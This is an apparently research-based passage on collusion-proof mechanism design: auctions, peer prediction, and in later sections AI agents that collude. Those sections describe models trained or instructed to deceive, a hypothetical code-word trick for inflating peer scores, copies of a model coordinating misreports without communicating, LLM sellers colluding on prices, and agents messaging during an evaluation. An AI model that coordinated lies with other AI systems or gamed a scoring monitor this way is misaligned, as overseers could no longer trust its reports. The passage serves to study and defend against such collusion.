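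The coalition may still want to change the decision if the original mechanism is inefficient. *Auction design in the presence of collusion* (Pavlov, 2008) gives an example in which a seller has one item and faces two bidders with values uniform between 0 and 1. The seller does best against honest bidders by keeping the item when both values are below 1/2, which gives an average revenue of 5/12. Under the new payments, the bidders together always owe 5/12, so they would prefer that the bidder with the higher value always get the item.

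Distrust prevents this because the coalition must leave its members enough to make them reveal their values honestly. Always giving the item to the higher bidder produces a total value of 2/3 on average, which leaves 1/4 after paying the seller. Honesty would require 1/3 in total, so the coalition would be short by 1/12. The seller's preferred decision produces a total value of 7/12 on average, which leaves 1/6 after paying the seller, exactly the amount that honesty then requires.

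The designer doesn't need to know who organises the coalition, whose interests it favours or whether members can pass items to each other, but the agents must be willing to bear all the risk. If the two suppliers' costs are 0.9 and 0.95, they bid 0.8 and about 0.82, and both lose money. They should still accept the contract if they care only about their average profit and don't know each other's costs. Suppliers who dislike risk would want extra pay, and those short of cash might not be able to take part. Everyone must also agree on the distribution of types, because the payments depend on averages calculated from it.

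With correlated types, the construction fails for two agents, in line with Laffont and Martimort's result, because one agent's winnings must come from the other, who then has a reason to report whatever makes the first agent lose the bet. A third agent can take the other side of the bet without affecting who wins it. Che and Kim prove that the construction works for almost every distribution with four or more agents, and with three if at least one of them has more than two possible types. In those cases, a designer can extract all the surplus, as Crémer and McLean's seller does, even though the agents collude, because rigging the bets only moves money among them.

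### Collusion over whether to take part

Che and Kim's guarantee depends on the agents accepting the contract before they collude. If the two suppliers compare costs first, they can both refuse whenever both costs exceed 2/3. This happens one time in nine and leaves the buyer with nobody to do the job.

Pavlov compares three auctions with two bidders. The first is a second-price auction with a reserve price of 1/2. The second charges each bidder a fixed fee of 5/24 to join, and after that the bidders pay only each other. The third, a pay-on-sale auction, lets bidders stay out for free. If only one bids, that bidder buys the item for 5/9. If both bid, the higher bidder gets the item and pays their bid to the loser, and the loser pays the seller 5/9. The table shows the seller's average revenue.

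| Auction | No collusion | Collusion after joining | Collusion before joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price with reserve | 0.417 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Fixed fee | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.344 |
| Pay on sale | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.417 |

Bidders who collude before joining the fixed-fee auction stay away whenever both values are below the total fee of 5/12. The seller then earns less than it would from a ring in the ordinary second-price auction. A designer who is unsure when the bidders will start colluding should therefore be wary of fixed fees.

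In the pay-on-sale auction, a ring could agree to buy the item whenever the higher value exceeds 5/9 and give it to the higher bidder. This would raise the pair's average total payoff from 0.167 to 0.168. But to keep members honest, the ring would have to give some of the money to bidders with low values. A bidder with a value of 1 would refuse, expecting 0.360 from the agreement and 0.375 from bidding independently. Pavlov proves that every other agreement that changes who gets the item also makes some possible bidder worse off.

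The seller can't always recover the full revenue this way. Pavlov's results cover one item, bidders whose values are independent draws from the same distribution, and a ring that includes everyone. Che and Kim independently reached many of the same results in later work, which also covers bidders whose values come from different distributions and rings that leave some bidders out.

### Partial coalitions and members who know each other's types

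When only some agents collude, they may profit at the expense of the others instead of the designer. Che and Kim's method handles this if types are independent and the designer can name two agents who belong to every possible coalition. The original mechanism must also make it worthwhile for each agent to take part and report honestly, whatever the others' types are. The designer then keeps everyone else's payments unchanged and makes the two named agents bear all the variation.

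Suppose two local firms and an outsider bid for a job, with costs uniform between 0 and 1. An honest second-price auction costs the buyer 1/2 on average. Under the adapted contract, the buyer always pays 1/2, and the outsider receives its second-price payment. If the local firms bid 0.7 and 0.9 and the outsider wins, the outsider receives 0.7, of which the local firms together pay 0.2. The buyer is safe from a coalition of the local firms, with or without the outsider. But one local firm could still collude with the outsider to raise the outsider's price at the other local firm's expense.

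Che and Kim leave open how much of this carries over to correlated types, where a coalition of two is again a problem even with many agents. Guo and Yannelis (2020), in *Robust Coalitional Implementation*, study a designer who knows neither which coalitions can form nor what the agents believe about each other. They find that only decision rules meeting stringent conditions can work in every such case.

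All these contracts weaken when the members know each other's types. In the public-good example with a 99 per cent chance of matching, the third party could save every mixed pair from the large fine without having to reward anyone for honesty, so the threat of the fine would no longer work. By Laffont and Martimort's formula, the government would then supply about 16.2 units to both mixed and low pairs, and a high type's expected payoff would rise from about 2 to 162.

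In the pay-on-sale auction, bidders who know each other's values can also carry out the agreement that a high-value bidder would otherwise refuse. They buy the item only when one of them values it at more than 5/9, which lowers the seller's average revenue from 0.417 to 0.384. In the fixed-fee auction, bidders who learn each other's values after joining may change who gets the item, but they still owe the seller 5/12.

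## Scoring reports against one another when the truth cannot be checked

In the mechanisms so far, agents report what a decision is worth to them. A designer may instead need reports about something the agents have observed, such as whether a repair was done well, and have no way to check them. The agents may not care how the designer uses the reports, but reporting honestly takes effort, and somebody may pay them to lie. *Peer scoring*, also called peer prediction, pays each agent according to how its report relates to the reports of others who observed the same thing. Like Crémer and McLean's side bets, it works because an agent's own information changes what it expects the others to report.

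### Why honesty is best when others are honest

In *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2009), Jurca and Faltings credit Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser with bringing this idea to online reviews in 2005. Miller and colleagues proved that a website can set payments that cover the effort of reviewing and make honesty each reviewer's best choice, as long as the others are honest.

Jurca and Faltings illustrate the method with a plumber. Good plumbers satisfy 90 per cent of their customers and bad ones satisfy 15 per cent. Alice picks a plumber who has an 80 per cent chance of being good, so she expects to be satisfied with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.75. Her experience then changes her opinion of the plumber. She puts the chance that another customer will be satisfied at 87 per cent if she was satisfied herself, and at 39 per cent if she was not.

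The website compares her report with one other customer's. If both customers report "good", she earns $1.54, and if both report "bad", she earns $2.62. If they disagree, she earns nothing. The table shows what she expects to earn when the other customer is honest.

| Alice's experience | Expected pay for reporting good | Expected pay for reporting bad |
|---|---|---|
| Good | $1.34 | $0.34 |
| Bad | $0.60 | $1.60 |

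In either case, she earns $1 more by being honest than by lying. If the plumber would pay customers $5 for a favourable review, the website can multiply both payments by a little more than five. The website never has to inspect the plumbing, but it has to know the probabilities, and the customers have to believe the same ones.

### Why agreeing on an answer can pay more

Two honest customers earn $1.40 each on average. If they both always report "bad", they match every time and earn $2.62 each. If they both always report "good", they earn $1.54 each. Neither can gain by reporting honestly while the other sticks to the agreed report, because a report that doesn't match pays nothing. They also don't have to pay attention to the work.

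Different payments would not solve the problem. Two honest customers both say "good" about 65 per cent of the time and both say "bad" about 15 per cent of the time. Their average pay is 0.65 times the payment for agreeing on "good" plus 0.15 times the payment for agreeing on "bad", which is always less than the larger of the two payments. Jurca and Faltings had shown earlier that every scheme of this kind, with two possible reports and a single report for comparison, has a lying equilibrium that pays more than honesty.

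This form of collusion needs very little organisation. The customers don't have to trust one another, share money or know who else is taking part. Jurca and Faltings suggest that someone could analyse the payments and post the most profitable answer on a public blog. Pairing strangers at random would not prevent this, since they could all have read the same blog.

Comparing each report with several others can lower the cost of honest reports, but the cheapest way to do this makes collusion more attractive. Jurca and Faltings prove that the cheapest scheme pays an agent only when all the other reports agree with its own. With four customers, this scheme lowers the average cost of an honest report to about $1.15, but four customers who always report "bad" earn about $3.27 each.

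### Paying for near-agreement

Jurca and Faltings instead pay for near-agreement. Even a good plumber sometimes does a bad job, so honest reports are rarely unanimous in a large group. With four customers, their scheme pays a customer whose report matches exactly two of the other three, about $6.29 for "good" and about $12.37 for "bad". Unanimous reports earn nothing. An agent who contradicts an otherwise unanimous group earns a tiny amount, so each agent gains by breaking any agreement that everyone give the same answer.

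The method requires at least four reports. The designer must reward a report of "bad" when a certain number of the other reports are favourable, and a report of "good" when a larger number are. To avoid rewarding unanimity, the smaller number cannot be zero and the larger cannot include all the other reports. With three other reports, the designer can use one and two, but with only two other reports, one is the only number available.

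A designer can save money by accepting a weaker guarantee, under which constant answers remain stable but pay slightly less than honest ones. The next table applies Jurca and Faltings's conditions to the plumber and keeps the $1 advantage for honesty.

| Scheme | Average cost of an honest report | Pay if all always say good | Pay if all always say bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match one other report | $1.40 | $1.54 | $2.62 |
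| Match all three others | $1.15 | $1.55 | $3.27 |
| Constant answers pay less than honesty | $1.30 | Just under $1.30 | Just under $1.30 |
| Constant answers are unstable | $1.82 | $0 | $0 |

Part of the extra cost in the last row comes from also ruling out the plan in which every customer reports the opposite of what they saw. Without that condition, the scheme would cost about $1.37. All these results assume that agents do not choose their reports at random.

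### How the type of coalition matters

The near-agreement scheme is effective against people who all follow the same public advice. Other coalitions can give their members different roles, compare observations or share money. The table summarises what a designer can achieve against each, according to Jurca and Faltings.

| Who may collude | How they collude | Best protection available |
|---|---|---|
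| Everyone | All follow one plan, chosen beforehand | Honesty is the only stable plan |
| Everyone | Members have different roles, chosen beforehand | Every stable lie leaves some member worse off than honesty |
| Everyone | Members compare observations before reporting | None |
| Everyone | Members make side payments | None |
| Up to half | No side payments | Honesty is usually each colluder's best report, whatever the other colluders do |
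| All but one | Side payments | Honesty maximises the coalition's total, at a high cost |

Suppose the four customers can assign roles, and three agree always to say "bad" while the fourth always says "good". Under the scheme in the last row of the earlier table, the three earn $12.37 each. The fourth earns only the tiny payment for contradicting a unanimous group, but would earn nothing by joining them, so the plan is stable. If the customers take turns being the fourth, they all earn far more than they would by being honest.

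Jurca and Faltings fix this by giving the tiny payment to a unanimous group instead of to the dissenter. The fourth customer then prefers to say "bad" too, which leaves everybody with almost nothing. With four customers, the only stable plans left are honesty, everyone always saying "good", and everyone always saying "bad", and the last two pay very little. But the fourth customer loses only a tiny amount by continuing to dissent, so even a very small bribe restores the plan.

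No scheme can make honesty the only equilibrium when agents can use different strategies from one another. Suppose that "good" pays more than "bad" when exactly k of the other agents say "good". Let k + 1 agents always say "good" and the rest always say "bad". None of those saying "good" wants to change. If one of the others would rather say "good", let that agent switch, and repeat until nobody else wants to switch or everyone says "good". The result is an equilibrium in which the reports don't depend on what the agents saw.

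Comparing observations before reporting is even more damaging. If Alice knows what the others will report, she can work out which of her two possible reports pays more. Her own experience doesn't affect which one that is, so no payment can give her a reason to say "good" after good work and "bad" after bad work.

When everyone may collude, no scheme can make honesty a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the others do. If some agents are certain to be honest, the designer can use their reports to discipline the rest, even without knowing which ones they are. For two colluders and two honest customers, Jurca and Faltings calculate these payments:

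| Alice's report | No others say good | One says good | Two say good | All three say good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | $1.575 | $3.575 | $0 | $0 |
| Good | $0 | $0 | $2.203 | $0.943 |

Alice earns $1 more by being honest, whatever her fellow colluder reports. An honest report costs only about $1.25 on average, less than under either scheme that protects against all four colluding. But if all four collude and always say "bad", each earns $1.575, so the designer has to be right about how many people are honest.

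Scoring reports against one another cannot prevent collusion once more than half the agents collude, because their reports can then offset any pattern in the honest ones. Below that limit, Jurca and Faltings tested 5,000 random problems and found payments that resisted the largest possible coalition in 99.98 per cent of them with five agents and in 96.3 per cent with 25. Resisting collusion added almost nothing to the cost while fewer than a third of the agents colluded, but the cost rose rapidly beyond that point.

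They also claim that the near-agreement scheme for four customers protects against three colluders if the fourth customer is honest, but the three can profit by always saying "bad". Each then earns $12.37 whenever the honest customer says "good", which happens 75 per cent of the time. That averages about $9.28 each, compared with $1.82 for honesty, and any one of them who switched to "good" would earn nothing. To prevent this, a designer would have to use the paper's slower method, which checks every plan available to the colluders and adds a condition against each. Its running time can grow exponentially with the number of reports, and their solver could not handle more than 15.

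### One owner with many accounts

A person who controls several accounts cares only about their total earnings. The payments above for two colluders do not quite stop such a person from gaining by misreporting. If one account has a good experience and the other a bad one, reporting "bad" from both earns about a cent more in total than reporting honestly.

Jurca and Faltings show that one honest outsider is enough to make honesty the owner's best policy. They treat the owner's reports as a forecast of what the outsider will say. With the same plumber, an owner with two accounts can report two, one or no good experiences, which corresponds to forecasting an 89, 70 or 19 per cent chance that the outsider will be satisfied. The designer pays the owner using a *proper scoring rule*, which gives forecasters the highest expected reward for stating the probability they actually believe. The owner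 therefore expects to earn the most by reporting the number of good experiences the accounts really had.

This is consistent with the earlier result that only posted prices resist pairs who share money. That result covers agents with private values for winning, whatever the others report, while this one assumes that the outsider is honest and that everyone knows the probabilities.

In Jurca and Faltings's simulations, the average payment grew exponentially once one owner controlled more than half the reports. Payments designed for an owner of five accounts may also fail against an owner of three, who has seen less and so makes a less accurate forecast. Jurca and Faltings think such failures will seldom matter in practice but do not prove it.

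### Scoring across many tasks

If agents report on many items, the designer can also remove the reward for constant answers by paying two agents when their answers on the same item match and charging them when their answers on different items match. Constant answers match in both cases, so the payment and the charge cancel.

Suppose Alice and Ben each review many plumbers of the kind described above. The website picks one plumber they have both reviewed and pays each of them $1 if their reports match. It then compares Alice's report on a second plumber with Ben's report on a third, and charges each of them $1 if those match. Honest reports on the same plumber match 80.5 per cent of the time. Honest reports on different plumbers match 62.5 per cent of the time, because most reports are favourable. Honesty therefore earns each of them 18 cents on average, while always saying "good" earns nothing.

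Choosing answers at random does no better. Let a be the probability that an agent says "good" after good work, and b the probability after bad work. If Alice and Ben each apply one such rule to every plumber, their average earnings are

$0.18 × (a − b for Alice) × (a − b for Ben)

An honest agent has a = 1 and b = 0, so the difference is 1, the maximum. An agent who ignores the work has a = b and earns nothing. The only other plan that earns the full 18 cents is for both agents to reverse all their reports. The website can run this scheme without knowing the probabilities, as long as honest reports on the same plumber agree more often than they would by chance.

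But Alice and Ben can still profit by agreeing on a pattern unrelated to quality. For example, they could say "good" about every plumber whose name starts with A to M and "bad" about the rest. If half the plumbers fall in each group, their reports on the same plumber always match, and their reports on different plumbers match half the time. They earn 50 cents each, nearly three times as much as they would by reporting honestly. The calculation behind the formula assumes that each agent's report depends only on the quality of work that agent saw. Agents can also coordinate on anything else that they both see and that varies between items.

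### Two AI agents with a reason to lie

The agents in these examples care only about the payment. In the example from the previous section, Bergemann and colleagues use peer scoring on AI agents that also prefer a particular action, and the rewards cancel that preference. The two states are equally likely. In state 1, both agents are type H, and in state 0, one is type L. The human wants both actions to match the state.

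A type H agent thinks the other is H with probability 2/3, while a type L agent is certain the other is H. An agent's score is twice the probability that an agent of its reported type would assign to the other's report, minus the sum of the squares of the probabilities that such an agent would assign to H and L. If both report H, for example, each scores 2 × 2/3 − (4/9 + 1/9) = 7/9.

| Agent's own report | Other agent reports H | Other agent reports L |
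|---|---|---|
| H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| L | 1 | −1 |

When both agents are honest, a type H agent scores 5/9 on average and a type L agent scores 1. An agent is H three quarters of the time, so its overall average is 2/3. The human always gets the right actions and receives a payoff of 1.

The paper's conditions for honesty cover one deviating agent at a time, and the example gives no payoffs for a coalition, but they can be worked out from the table. If both agents always report H, each scores 7/9 instead of 2/3, and the human's payoff falls from 1 to 1/2. But either agent could raise its own score from 7/9 to 1 by switching to L. An agreement to always report H therefore holds only if something enforces it or if both agents try to maximise their combined score.

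Two other ways of ignoring the state need no enforcement, because neither agent can gain by switching alone. In one, the first agent always reports L and the second always reports H, and they score 1 and 1/9. Their total is lower than under honesty, so they have little reason to agree on this unless the first agent can impose it. In the other, each agent ignores its type and independently reports H with probability 5/6. Reporting L and reporting H then have the same expected score of 2/3. Each agent earns the same under honesty, so they have no reason to prefer honest reports, but the human's payoff is again 1/2. Even agents that never cooperate may therefore settle on useless reports.

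### Tests with language models

Bergemann and colleagues assume that the designer knows what each type of agent believes about the others. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, get the probabilities from a language model instead. Several models, called participants, answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant was to give the answer it gave, first without seeing another participant's answer and then after seeing it. If A is the answer shown to the expert and B is the answer it has to predict, the participant that wrote A scores

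log Pr(B given A) − log Pr(B)

The score is log 2, or about 0.69, if seeing A doubles the expert's probability for B, and −0.69 if A misleads the expert and halves that probability. The procedure repeats this for every pair of participants and adds up the scores. The expert first sees some earlier questions with both participants' answers, which helps it learn how the two usually answer.

Constant answers receive no reward here either, because an expert that already expects an answer learns nothing from seeing it. Qiu and colleagues prove that, when all the models share the same beliefs about how answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward. If their beliefs differ, a weaker version of this result holds when there are enough participants and experts.

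These results assume that each participant's answer depends only on their private beliefs. Qiu and colleagues say their theorems do not cover collusion. In principle, two participants could agree on a different code word for each question and both include it in their answers. If the expert had learned to expect a match, and each word was one of 1,000 equally likely words, the match alone would add log 1,000, or about 6.9, to each participant's score.

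Qiu and colleagues tested whether the scores could make a model more truthful. They first trained a model with 8 billion parameters (a rough measure of size) on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then formed 120,000 pairs of new answers and trained the model to prefer the answer with the higher peer score in each pair. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters and was not given the correct answers. Asking a judge model to grade the answers directly worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. However, only one of the four participants that supplied the answers had instructions to deceive, so the experiment tested peer scoring in a mostly honest group.

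A weak expert can sometimes detect deception better than a strong one. Qiu and colleagues explain that a strong expert can often work out the answer alone, so another participant's answer makes little difference to its prediction. A weak expert has to rely on the answers it sees, so an honest answer helps its prediction more and a deceptive one harms it more. In tests with one honest and one deceptive copy of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5, an expert with 1.5 billion parameters gave the honest copy the higher score on 77 per cent of the questions, but an expert with 3 billion parameters from the same family did so on only 44 per cent.

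The scores are also more reliable in some subjects than in others. The correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores tended to go with less accurate answers.

In their tests related to collusion, Qiu and colleagues used four copies of the same 8-billion-parameter model and told one, two or three of them to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive copy scored worse than the honest ones, but once two were deceptive, the deceptive copies scored better. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest copies still scored better when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were.

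Qiu and colleagues also compared each participant's score with what it would have received by switching to deception while the others' answers stayed the same. With the smaller expert, honesty scored higher on average in all three groups. This comparison tests individual truthfulness, or whether one model has a reason to start lying on its own, but not whether several models could gain by changing their answers together.

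The deceptive copies in these experiments were instructed to give false but convincing answers, but they answered separately and could not agree on which false answer to give. They were therefore not colluding in the sense used for auctions and reviews. Models that chose the same false answer would probably score higher, because the expert could more easily predict one model's answer from another's. The 360-million-parameter expert's results with two and three deceptive copies are therefore encouraging evidence about models that deceive independently, but little evidence about models that coordinate.

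## AI subsystems that share training or objectives

In the peer-scoring tests, the deceptive copies of a language model answered separately and could not agree on a false answer. AI systems in real use may have better opportunities. Developers already combine the votes of several models to decide which of two answers is better, and those models may share weights, training data or a reward. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, list collusion as one of the core ways in which groups of AI systems can fail, alongside miscoordination and conflict. In July 2026, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged messages during an evaluation, according to METR (August 2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*

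People who want to collude usually have separate interests, and they have to find partners, learn about each other's types, divide the gain and enforce the agreement. The table shows how far these obstacles apply to four kinds of AI group. These groups can overlap, since copies of one model may also share an objective.

| Restraint | Copies of one model | Models tuned from one base | Models from different developers | Agents with one objective |
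|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding partners | Weak, because copies can predict one another | Unknown | Remains, unless they can talk or meet often | Gone |
| Private information | Remains if their inputs differ | Remains | Remains | Remains, but no agent gains by hiding it |
| Dividing the gain | Depends on whom each copy serves | Depends on the tuning | Remains | Gone |
| Enforcement | Weak when all copies face the same choice | Unknown | Remains | Gone |
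| Separate interests | Depends on whom each copy serves | Depends on the tuning | Usually remain | Gone |

### Copies of one model

Copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers it learns in training. They differ only in their input and in the random choices they make when producing text. A copy that finds a profitable lie can therefore expect other copies in the same position to find it too.

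In Green and Laffont's example of a public project, a supporter loses by exaggerating alone, but two supporters who exaggerate together both gain. Suppose that the supporters are copies of one model, that they know the opponent's value, and that each expects its partner to report whatever it reports itself. Each then does best by exaggerating enough to get the project approved without any tax, and they can do this without communicating. The mechanism makes truthful reporting best for each agent when the other reports are held fixed, but these copies expect their reports to change together. It is unclear how reliably current models reason in this way.

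Prediction helps less when coalition members need different roles. Suppose two copies of a model bid in a second-price auction for clients who value the item at 100 and 80, against an outsider's bid of 30. One copy should bid 100 and the other 0, but neither knows whose client has the higher value. Both could bid 0 for any client with a value below 90. That works for values of 100 and 80, but with values of 85 and 80 they would both bid 0 and lose the item to the outsider. To do better, they need to communicate.

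The two copies also have separate interests if each cares only about its own client's profit. The copy that lets the other win then needs compensation for its client, as a human bidder would. If training has given the model an aim of its own, every copy shares that aim and no compensation is necessary. The instructions a copy receives don't determine which is true.

Copies of a model do not always give the same answer. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), language models predicted the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. Sixteen votes from one model carried about as much information as 1.9 to 2.6 independent votes. Their answers also depend on the prompt. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had each of five models judge pairs of answers under two different prompts. On one dataset, two prompts to the same model produced fewer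 shared errors than two different models did, and on another they produced more.

Having many agents gives little protection against copies. Green and Laffont's result for large populations requires a coalition to grow much more slowly than the population, but copies may make up a fixed share of the agents at any population size. In the earlier example with 10,000 agents and a limit of 10 on each report, two colluders can seldom change the decision, because the total typically varies by about 100. If a tenth of the agents are copies, they can add 10,000 to the total, so they decide the outcome almost every time. With a million agents, the same share of copies can add a million to a total that typically varies by about 1,000, which makes their advantage ten times larger.

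A designer who knows which reports come from copies can use the exception for known coalitions and count the copies as one reporter. In a vote, this loses little information if 16 copies' answers carry only about as much information as two independent ones. Grouping the copies is more awkward when they act for different clients, who still have to agree on how to split the group's payment.

### Models tuned from one base

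Developers often train a base model once and then tune it for several jobs. One version might learn to prepare bids and another to check them. Neither version can reliably predict the other's behavior from its own, but both keep much of what the base model learned, including its blind spots.

Hossain and colleagues tuned two judges from the same Qwen model, changing only the random seed. The correlation between the two judges' errors was 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they were about 8 percentage points more likely to give the same wrong answer if they shared a base architecture, after allowing for other differences such as accuracy. Having the same developer added about 7 points.

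A shared blind spot makes two models more likely to settle on the same false answer, but it doesn't mean that either would lie to benefit the other. It is unknown whether models tuned from one base can recognise each other, or whether separate tuning gives them separate aims. The designer therefore has to choose between counting the models as one reporter, which discards some independent information, and counting them separately, which leaves the scheme open to a coalition. Posted prices avoid this choice because they are safe however the agents group themselves.

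### Models from different developers

Models from different developers face most of the same restraints on collusion as people do. They usually work for different owners, receive different inputs and can't be sure how the others will behave. But they were trained on many of the same texts. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that their training data include textbook accounts of oligopoly, a market with few sellers, and that they may use this knowledge without instruction. Two models may therefore both know a standard scheme before they deal with each other, such as keeping prices high and punishing anyone who undercuts.

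Simpler programs can learn to collude without reading about collusion. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a simulation by Calvano and colleagues in which independent programs learned to set prices by trial and error. The programs came to charge more than the competitive price, although they couldn't communicate and nobody had programmed them to collude. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), the stability of this kind of collusion depends on the timing of price changes and on what the programs can observe.

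*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* also cites 2025 work in which language models colluded on prices under many differently worded prompts, possibly faster than programs that learn by trial and error.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) is the experiment closest to a reporting scheme. In a continuous double auction, buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and a trade occurs when a bid meets an asking price. An asking price is in effect a report of the lowest price the seller will accept. If two sellers who would each accept 80 both ask for 95, they are jointly misreporting, but either could take the other's trade by asking for 94.

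Language models played all the buyers and sellers, and each could save one new memory per round. Most of the sellers ran on GPT-4.1, and one experiment compared it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Sellers colluded significantly more when they could talk to one another in ordinary language. Oversight by a regulator reduced collusion, while pressure to make more profit made it start sooner and become stronger. Groups that mixed the two models were not always less prone to collude than single-model groups.

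Idowu and colleagues cite a more hopeful result from Keppo and colleagues, who found that language models colluded less when there were more agents and more varied algorithms. The findings are compatible, since variety may reduce collusion in some markets and not in others, but a designer should test a particular mixture of models before relying on it. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both date from the first half of 2025, so newer models may behave differently. The evidence comes from simulations, because companies have only recently begun to let language models set prices and there is little public data from real markets.

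Colluders may also have different roles in a market. *Institutional AI* describes work by Affonso (2026) in which sales platforms and sellers separately learned complementary strategies for exploiting the biases of AI shopping assistants. A designer who looks for collusion only among rival sellers would miss this.

### Agents with one objective

A developer may reward a group of agents for a joint result, such as a team's total profit. Each agent's reward then depends on the total, not on which member earns it. No agent needs persuading to join a collusive agreement, the members don't have to divide the gains, and an agent that broke the agreement would only reduce its own reward.

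Agents that share an objective may still hold different information, but they have no reason to lie to one another about it. This defeats contracts that rely on distrust between agents. Laffont and Martimort's contracts, for example, weaken once the agents know each other's types, and agents with the same objective can truthfully tell each other their types if they have a way to communicate.

T-truthfulness is the right standard for such a group because it limits the group's total payoff, which is what the agents are trying to maximise. The strong standard is too weak. One member's loss counts as a deterrent under it, but an agent rewarded for the total would accept that loss without a bribe. The number t should be at least the number of agents that share the reward.

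Even full protection against lying may not give the designer a good decision. Suppose nine AI reviewers each report how many hours of testing they prefer for new software, and the designer uses the median. Four reviewers prefer 40, 45, 50 and 60 hours. The other five receive a shared bonus for an early release and all prefer 10 hours. If everyone reports honestly, the median is 10.

The median rule is strongly group-strategyproof, and the five have not broken it or tried to. The rule guarantees only that a group can't do better by misreporting its preferences, which doesn't help a designer who wants something different from what the majority wants. If the designer knows about the shared bonus and counts the five as one reviewer, the reports are 10, 40, 45, 50 and 60, and the median is 45.

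### When shared errors look like collusion

Several AI systems may give the same false report because they agreed to, or because each made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues illustrate how hard it can be to tell the difference. In their hiring simulation, up to 20 firms each use a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interview the top quarter. Even with 20 firms, about 20 per cent of the applicants get no interview anywhere. If the firms ranked people at random, the figure would be 0.3 per cent. A rejected applicant might suspect a blacklist, although the models never exchanged a word. (Some of the agreement is legitimate, because all the models may recognise that an applicant is unsuitable.)

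Across 14,042 questions with four possible answers, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different developers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reported that models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

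A simple formula converts this overlap into a number of independent votes. If n reporters have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times as large as it would be for independent reporters. They are therefore worth about

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families, which judged how pairs of sentences were related in meaning. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

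| Reporters | Source | Correlation | Independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 votes from one model | *The Judge Knows When It Knows* | 0.34 to 0.51 | 1.9 to 2.6 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each | Hossain and colleagues | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Nine models from seven families | Kohli | 0.39 | 2.2 |

The rows come from different tasks, and one model's figure measures how often votes agree, whether right or wrong, so the table is not a ranking. It shows, however, that choosing models from three leading developers doesn't guarantee three independent opinions. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time on one dataset, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

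A designer can get more independence by mixing models of different strength. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three leading models from different developers, because the small models made more errors.

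*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) suggests a way to choose models that differ. Tieman and Markou measured how many patterns two models' answers share by how well the answers compress together, adjusting for which characters the models use. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, the pairs whose texts differed most had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. Differences in the meaning of the answers had almost no effect. Even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would explain, and Tieman and Markou have not tested whether choosing models this way improves a group's decisions.

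A designer can try to tell a shared error from a joint lie by changing the payments. Suppose reviewers earn more for agreeing on "approve" than on "reject". If the designer reverses the payments and the reviewers switch their answers on the same items, they are probably responding to the payments. If they keep making the same mistakes, shared error is more likely. The test fails against agents whose objective is a particular decision, since they would also ignore the payments. Preventing communication is also informative, but copies that can predict one another may coordinate without communicating.

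A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether an answer it shares with other models is correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models tended to repeat their shared wrong answers when asked again, although this rests on only a dozen or so shared errors.

Collusion and shared errors also need different remedies. A payment rule can make a joint lie unprofitable, but it can't correct an agent's honest mistake. For shared errors, Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of questions with trusted answers to find out which judges get the same questions wrong, and allowing for this when counting votes. Peer scoring needs particular care because it rewards models that share a mistake for agreeing on it.

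### Whether diversity can prevent collusion

The engineer K. Eric Drexler has argued that collusion is avoidable even among systems far more capable than people. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates the case he made in a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*. Collusion is easiest among a few similar agents that communicate freely, interact repeatedly and can see what the others do. It is also easier when the plan can survive a few defectors. A designer can reverse all these conditions by using many agents with different histories and opposed objectives, limiting who can talk to whom, and giving each agent a single decision and little information about the wider situation.

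Drexler adds that good engineering tends to produce these conditions anyway. A designer who wants reliable answers will ask several different systems for proposals and have others look for faults. Any one critic may then be able to expose a deception.

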